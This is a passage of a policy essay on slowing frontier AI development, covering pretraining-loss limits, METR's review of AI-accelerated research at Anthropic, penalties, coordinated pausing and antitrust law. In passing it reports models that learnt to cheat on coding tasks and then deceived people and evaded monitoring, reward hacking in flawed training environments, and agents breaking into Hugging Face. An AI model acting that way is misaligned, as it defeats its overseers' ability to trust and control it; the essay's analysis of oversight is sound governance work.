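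But compute is only loosely related to ability. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it used for GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was much more capable, because OpenAI got more out of the later stages of training. A cap on compute could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. Epoch AI expected later models to need more compute again, but better algorithms let a company do more with the same amount. A company could also stay under a cap by splitting its training into several runs and counting only the last.

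Anthropic has suggested tracking how a developer divides its compute between different kinds of work, which might reveal a change of priorities before a new model appears. But the developer decides how to label each experiment, and research on making a model follow instructions could count as either safety work or product development. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

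### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their progress by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first of two main stages in training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and pretraining loss measures how well it then predicts text it was not trained on. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives a reward for good results.

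Suppose a text has *N* tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ to the one that came second, and so on. The loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A lower loss, *L*, means better predictions. Perplexity, which is *e* to the power *L*, measures the same thing. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, making it as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

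GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent OpenAI model about 0.76, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that these models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Steps this small may still bring large gains in ability. Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared in quick succession in a single Slack thread. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He also thinks a similar burst of discoveries in how to train AI could come as early as 2027.

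His remedy is a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone, and the next limit would then apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Unlike a fixed six-month delay, this would tie the speed of development to progress in safety. But a company waiting at a limit would be keen to announce that it had reached the milestone, so somebody else would need to judge whether it had, and an SRO could do so.

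Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that loss can inform safety standards shared between developers, because specific tests soon become too easy, whereas OpenAI has used loss for years. He acknowledges that loss does not indicate which tasks a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He also acknowledges that OpenAI calculated its figures on its own source code, so they can't be compared directly with another company's.

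A body could deal with part of this by testing every member's model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. But *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's training data and tokenizer largely determine how its loss on one set of text relates to its loss on other data and tasks. Two companies' models could therefore have the same loss on the secret text but differ in ability.

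A less ambitious approach is to compare each developer only with its own past results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this would be enough at first, and calls on every frontier developer to publish its figures. A body could then limit how fast each member's loss falls. This would suit the leader by protecting its lead, but companies further behind might refuse to join.

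### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it leaves out reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and it could push them towards riskier training.

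Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how much loss leaves out. The index combines many test results into one score, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of tests, mostly its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The table puts both sets of scores next to the losses that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists from Kaplan's article.

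| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Over those 11 months the loss fell by only 0.002, so the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40.5% to 40.6%. But the score on the public index rose by 18 points, well beyond the margins of error Epoch AI gives for the two scores. That is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out more than a year apart. A body that looked only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

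Suppose the body had set a limit at 0.89. GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have had to wait for the next safety milestone, while o3 could have gone ahead despite scoring 10 to 12 points higher on both indexes. Kaplan found the same problem in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan argues that a company could manipulate the figure with almost no sacrifice, because changes to training can worsen a model's loss without making the finished model weaker. For example, a developer whose limit depended on the model's loss on computer code might leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. The body would then have to inspect the whole training process to know whether the figure was meaningful.

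Kaplan's remaining concern is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. A model trained for rewards may learn to get them in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, models that had learnt to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring (极客慢生活, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, 2026). In its reply, Anthropic also raised the problem that a developer could spend the wait looking for better training methods (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The developer's next model might then far exceed the old limit as soon as the body lifted it.

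Kaplan proposes instead to keep tracking loss and add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He is also willing to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Pachocki had also wanted measurements besides loss, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Kaplan's examples make a strong case against relying on loss alone. But Anthropic owns most of the tests behind its index, so a body that wanted to use the index would need its own tests.

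### When the tests run out

Tests of finished models come closest to measuring what a pacing agreement is about, but models are quickly becoming too good for them. CORE-Bench, for instance, asks a model to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. Once every good model scores close to 100%, a body can't use the test to tell whether one is still improving.

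METR measures AI agents by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. This length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The scale has no fixed top, but it is difficult to find tasks that are long enough. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which was close to the most METR could measure without writing new ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

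A developer could also lower a model's score by giving it too little time or too few tools, or by testing it before the last stage of training. So the body would have to run the tests itself, on the latest version, with people who know how to get the model to perform at its best.

Measuring how much AI research is done by AI would show directly whether models were speeding up the work on their successors. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that in September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person, on the same day that Pachocki called for a slowdown. But that figure measures the amount of work the agents did, not its value. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that models were improving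 only about twice as fast as before. Faster staff may not speed up progress by the same amount, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait weeks for a training run, or fail.

Anthropic worries most about the point when AI starts leading research by making important decisions, such as which direction to pursue. A company could disguise this by having a person approve every AI proposal, so inspectors would need to ask researchers where their ideas came from as well as count hours.

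### METR at Anthropic

METR has tried something close to the inspection that a pacing agreement would need. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

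Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

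METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

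These estimates help show what is happening, but they would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. If a pacing agreement had forbidden members to go faster than twice their old rate, nobody could have told from METR's main estimate of 1.9 whether Anthropic had broken it. In Worley's game, a body that could take no more than the winner's profit had to catch over two-thirds of racers. With measurements this uncertain, it could probably catch that many only by accusing many innocent companies too.

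The assessment did correct the impression Anthropic had given the public. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

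Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where the gaps were and list what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

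METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. But one member of the team had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also recognised that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. FINRA's examiners don't have this worry, because a broker can't refuse to let them in.

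### Evaluators who stay

At the rate METR measured, the tasks that AI agents can manage would have become about 60% longer during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. A body that inspected each developer every two years, as INPO inspected nuclear plants, would miss several generations of models.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. They will come from several organisations and have access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. OpenAI is also exploring the idea. The website that hosts Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot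 with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations".

Permanent evaluators could notice a new model when staff start using it, and could compare what managers report with what researchers are doing. But they would spend every day with the people they were checking, and might hope to work for the company later. Using several organisations reduces the risk that all of them will become too friendly with the company. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce it further, but each evaluator would arrive knowing the last company's secrets.

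### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

To confirm that a developer is holding back, an inspector may need to know how efficiently it trains models, what is slowing it down and what it expects to achieve next. A competitor could use the same information to go faster. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one.

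Publishing even a single measure has drawbacks. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. If the model by Armstrong and colleagues is right, such figures could also make a race more dangerous by showing a leader that its rivals are close behind.

INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would therefore suit an AI body badly. The body would need its own technical staff, with restrictions on how soon they could join a rival of a company they had inspected. They could study everything and tell the other members only whether each company was within the limit. Even that would reveal something. If the body announced that a company had reached a loss of 0.70 and was waiting for a safety milestone, its rivals would know exactly what loss they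 had to match. A quarterly statement that all members had complied would reveal less, but members would have to trust the inspectors because they could not check the evidence themselves.

The body could earn some of that trust by no longer letting the company under inspection decide what to redact. Its inspectors would write a full report for a supervising agency and a shorter one for members and the public. A second team could draw its own conclusion from the same evidence without seeing the first team's. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have asked for its training methods to be left out of the public version of METR's assessment, but someone else would have made the decision.

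## What could a body do to a member that breaks the agreement?

Inspections deter racing only if companies that fail them are penalised. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing AI agreements, and suggests only severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Governments impose such sanctions, so a private body would need to find its own penalties.

A penalty has to be large compared with the prize, which in Worley's game means more than $2 trillion. Someone has to be able and willing to impose it, and it has to take effect before the harm, because a fine can't undo a catastrophe or take away a decisive lead. The table applies these tests to nine possible penalties.

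| Penalty | Size beside the prize | Who must act | Before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity and expulsion | Small, unless staff leave | The body | Rarely |
| Loss of a deposit | No more than the deposit | A trustee | Only by deterring |
| Loss of shared research | Small for the leader | Other members | Rarely |
| A return to racing | Large, but everyone suffers | Other members | Only with quick detection |
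| Refusal of compute | Potentially the whole prize | Cloud and chip suppliers | Yes, if the developer rents |
| Dearer insurance | Probably small | Insurers | Only by deterring |
| Loss of government contracts | No more than the contracts | Government | Possibly |
| Loss of a liability shield | Depends on later lawsuits | Legislators and courts | Only by deterring |
| Suspension of a model | Potentially the whole prize | Government | Yes, if it covers internal use |

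### Penalties the members control

A body can name or expel an offender without anyone's permission. Employees might care about this even if customers don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Researchers who refused to work for a developer that had broken a safety agreement might slow it down more than bad press would. But public pressure can fade, and a developer with a very profitable model may put up with it, as Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated pausing* (2023).

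Members could also deposit money with an independent trustee, who would pay it out if inspectors confirmed a breach. That way, the body would not have to collect a fine from an unwilling company. No developer could deposit $2 trillion, but a smaller sum might prevent a smaller breach. If releasing a model early was worth $5 billion and inspectors caught half of such breaches, a deposit of just over $10 billion would be enough to remove the expected gain.

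Withholding shared research would do the leading developer little harm, because it has the least to learn from the others. A developer that was behind would lose more, but might respond by taking more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The 338 participants analysed were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The finding about falling behind came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs repeating. Withholding safety research from a reckless developer would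 also be a mistake because that developer needs it most.

The other members can also threaten to go back to racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this threat can keep two profit-seeking firms to a safe pace without government, if the danger to their own profits is great enough. The threat needs no court or trustee, but carrying it out would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

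The threat is weaker if a firm can hide a new model and build a lead before its rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about a pause between the United States and China, finds that the time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could reach the level of the most advanced paused models sooner. An inspection schedule adequate at the start of a pause might be too slow a few years later.

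### Penalties that depend on outsiders

Refusing compute is the strongest penalty that private companies could impose, because it can stop a training run before anyone has a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict a developer's access during a pause. Providers could also restrict the use of finished models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state operator, and controls on a provider's platform don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

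Suppliers might not cooperate if the body asked them to cut off a member. A cloud company would lose a large customer, and Google would be judging a rival while running its own data centres and designing its own chips. A chipmaker can withhold new chips, but those it has already sold will keep working. Nvidia, the main supplier, may be reluctant to withhold even new chips, since 李 reports that its chief executive publicly opposed a White House plan for a public-private AI regulator.

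Higher insurance premiums helped INPO discipline its members, but they would work on AI developers only if the law first required developers to buy insurance. Governments could more easily stop buying from an offender, but if the offender has the best model, it may be the supplier that officials least want to lose.

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a liability shield that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accepted private oversight. A member that lost the shield for breaking the agreement would pay only if someone later suffered harm and sued, and it couldn't pay more than it owned. Amodei opposes weakening liability in this way (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

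The US government has already suspended models. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* covers the White House's decision to halt a deployment in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government can evidently act quickly once it finds a legal power to use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for a specific power to block or deter dangerous deployments, backed by fines based on a company's global revenue that rise with each offence.

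A ban on deployment would not stop a company from using a model internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. To prevent an incident like that, someone would need the power to stop training and internal use as well.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how a pause might spread from one developer to the rest. Their scheme has five steps:

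1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
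5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that started the pause.

A failed test starts the pause, so developers can carry on as normal until there is evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to count as a failure. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
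|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

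They thought the mutual auditor struck the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses. Nobody had tried the scheme, so they had no evidence of how it would work in practice.

### Four developers and one failed test

Suppose developer A's new model breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test, without human help. Developer B is training a similar model, C already sells one, and D is building something quite different. A three-month pause would cost each of them $2 billion. A developer that carried on while the others paused would instead gain $5 billion by taking their customers. I invented these figures to show how the versions differ.

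If pausing is voluntary, A has a reason to keep the result quiet. If A publishes it, B has to choose between pausing, which loses it $2 billion, and continuing, which gains it $5 billion, and only public opinion discourages it from continuing. B may also doubt that all three of its rivals will pause.

Now suppose the four have signed a pausing agreement with a $4 billion penalty. B can carry on, pay the penalty and still make $1 billion, whereas it would lose $2 billion by pausing. The penalty has to exceed $7 billion to change B's mind, or $14 billion if B has an even chance of escaping detection. Alaga and Schuett recognise that courts often can't force a company to do what it promised, only to pay for not doing it, so they suggest very large penalties that depend on revenue.

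C is supposed to restrict access to the model it already sells, but it can't do that if it has published the weights. D will argue that the pause doesn't apply because its design is too different, and Alaga and Schuett don't define how similar two models have to be for the pause to cover both.

A mutual auditor could deal with D by running the same test on D's model. It could also check that A's failure was genuine, since a leading developer might fake one to hold its rivals back. But the auditor still couldn't make B stop, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition law might treat this arrangement as a joint restriction on output. If the law required B to stop, a regulator could fine it or use any stronger powers the law provided, though developers may have lobbied for a weak law.

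The members would argue again about when to end the pause. A's model needs the most work, so B, C and D will probably want to restart before A is ready. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so all four might end the pause with stronger models.

Since 2023, developers have mostly slowed down alone, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. In November 2026 Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training it. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the 14-day wait might grow. Neither measure depends on a failed test or requires anything of rivals. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic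 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models remained before a critical point, as he supposes, the waits would add only 12 weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, but still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Some of what coordinated pausing would need is also being developed. In September six companies promised the White House independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes these commitments as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Audits and incident reports could provide the first step in a coordinated pause and the warning to other developers, but they would not oblige anyone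 to pause.

### When do voluntary commitments work?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can choose whether to make a binding promise. Two developers race to complete 100 steps. In each round, a safe developer pays 1 and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances 1.5. They share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which the two developers split if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round, calculated from these values.

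| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *p*) | 77 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is below about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Above about 78%, the risk is high enough that safe development spreads without any rules. Between those values, developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. When *p* is 60%, for example, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each, but an unsafe developer earns 61 against a safe rival.

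Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to be safe. The promise binds them only if both make it. If a developer breaks it, a penalty cuts that developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Either the rival imposes the penalty, which slows the rival too, or an outside institution does. A developer that refuses to promise can be unsafe without punishment.

The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new. Some promise and cheat, some keep their promises but leave punishment to others, and some keep their promises and punish cheats. Others refuse to promise and are either always safe or always unsafe.

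Over part of the middle range, commitments did better than either no rules or a blanket rule that punished all unsafe development. With no rules, unsafe developers took over. Under the blanket rule, they remained common if punishing was expensive. When developers could make promises, those that did so and punished cheats became the most common type in the lower part of the range. These developers developed unsafely against rivals that refused to promise, so refusing gave a rival no advantage over them.

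At low risk, commitments work better than a blanket rule because they let developers take risks that pay off on average. An earlier model, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), showed that effective punishment that set the punisher back only a little could suppress those risks too. At high risk, all the approaches led to safe development. The pattern was similar when an institution punished, though a weaker penalty of 0.5 gave poorer results in the middle range.

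These results are much less reassuring for AGI than they sound. In the model, an unsafe developer that causes a disaster loses its own earnings but harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking. Including any harm to the public would greatly widen the range in which rules are needed. Developers in the model also know at once who has cheated and can slow the cheat down directly. Refusing compute is the only private penalty that works similarly. Han and colleagues expect the same broad pattern with more than two players, but had no data on how risky real AI development is. The model is useful mainly for showing how a commitment can work, and gives no reliable estimate of how often developers would keep one.

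### The exit problem

A developer in Han's model avoids all punishment by refusing to promise, and a member of a voluntary body can do much the same by resigning. So the body usually can't impose a penalty greater than what the member would lose by leaving. If membership is worth $1 billion to a developer and the body fines it $3 billion, the developer will leave. A deposit raises the limit if the body can keep the money after the member resigns, but a developer that might want to race later has good reason not to pay one.

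The leading developer is likely to be the most important member and the hardest to keep. It learns least from the others and may have the best chance of winning a race. Its departure would also release members that had agreed to hold back only if it held back too. Anthropic, for example, promises in its current policy to match its competitors' precautions only when there is strong evidence about all the relevant competitors.

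A body that fears losing its leading member will be tempted to overlook that member's breaches or settle for a token penalty. The chemical industry's association kept its members partly by never expelling any of them. Smaller members would soon notice if the leading member got special treatment, and might start cheating too.

The body could slow departures by requiring six months' notice and continuing its inspections until the notice ran out. The other members would then have time to respond before the leaver could race in secret. The body could also ask cloud providers to apply the same limits to non-members, so resigning would not restore a developer's access to compute. Neither measure is as strong as compulsory membership, because a developer could ignore the notice period and use its own data centres. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop doing business with the public, and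 only a law could impose a similar condition on AI developers.

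## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Deposits, notice periods and shared penalties require a detailed agreement between competitors. In the United States, companies that agree with rivals to produce less can face criminal charges, and customers can sue them for three times their losses. A body set up to stop an AGI race would therefore face a legal problem from the start.

### One rule, two tests

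Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Because almost any contract restrains trade a little, the courts have since 1911 read this as a ban only on unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. A court will not consider the reasons for them, because such agreements so rarely do any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

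The court's choice of test often decides the case. Michael Carrier of Rutgers Law School reviewed rule-of-reason judgments from 1999 to 2009 and found that plaintiffs lost 97% of them at the first step.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that slows down by itself doesn't break it. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

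### From shared tests to an agreed pause

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk surveys ways developers could cooperate on safety. The table shows roughly how a court might treat four of them.

| What developers agree on | Probable test | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing models | Rule of reason | Sharing release plans along with the results |
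| Minimum safety standards | Rule of reason | A standard that shuts out newcomers |
| Conditions for releasing a model | Uncertain | A common date, or a rule that one member's failure delays the rest |
| A pause in development | Quite possibly illegal per se | Penalties, which help to prove an agreement |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain why they excluded unreleased models. The legal risk grows when test results reveal what a company will sell and when. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the US antitrust agencies that exchanges of plans for future output and innovation "should remain highly suspect". A pacing body would need such plans, which is another reason to let only its own inspectors see them.

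Common standards are usually lawful if the process for setting them is fair. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a fire safety association's meeting and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers in 1988 (*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*). The AI equivalent would be a testing requirement that the largest developers had designed to be more than their smaller rivals could afford.

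Release conditions are harder to classify. A rule that every member must pass the same biological weapons risk test before releasing a model resembles a product standard if each can do so at its own speed, but an agreement that no member will release anything before March resembles a cartel's production quota.

A pause looks like a limit on output because competitors agree to stop developing and selling products for a while. Arguing that the pause applied only to research, not sales, wouldn't help much. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

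In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that output limits are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". It applied the rule of reason anyway, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things. Developers can build AI models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to claim the same exception.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead applies the law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The legal risk is low if each developer decides on its own to pause, but high if developers sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, would also be a plaintiff's best evidence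 of an agreement.

### The engineers' safety argument

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to bid too low and cut corners, endangering the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and a trade association could not override that choice on the grounds that competition was bad for its own industry. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether bidding made buildings less safe.

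The Court did accept that a code of ethics could deal with deceptive bids. An AI body could similarly defend a rule about how members contain a dangerous model. But the case for a body like Worley's is that competition itself makes developers careless, which is very close to what the engineers argued.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. This might persuade a judge, but a bridge collapse can also kill people who did not hire the engineer. Developers might do better to argue that a short pause produces more reliable models, which customers want. Unlike the first argument, this one is about competition, but it would work only if the court had already agreed to use the rule of reason.

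### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that most US states had written into law by the 1970s. It requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it in 1971. Hydrolevel's device included a time delay.

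John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking the society whether a time delay was acceptable. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. The reply went out on the society's letterhead and implied that a device with a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it against Hydrolevel.

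The society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable in 1982 because the two men had used the authority it gave them and it was in the best position to prevent such abuse. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a standards body found liable usually pays actual damages instead of triple damages if it follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the government of its work. The companies taking part do not get this protection.

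An AI body could repeat the society's mistake if an engineer from one developer decided whether a rival's safety tests met the standard. It would be safer to leave these decisions to independent staff and publish the rulings.

Punishing outsiders is even riskier. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It had inspectors, fines and its own tribunal, and more than 12,000 shops had agreed to cooperate. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott in 1941, without accepting the Guild's argument that copying was wrong. If an AI body persuaded cloud companies to refuse computing power to developers that would not join, it could expect a similar lawsuit.

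### Immunity for supervised bodies

Securities SROs get more protection from antitrust law, but only when the SEC oversees the conduct in question. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to disconnect their private wires to Harold Silver, a Texas broker, without telling him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law. The SEC had no power at the time to review the exchange's order, so immunity would have left Silver with no effective way to challenge it.

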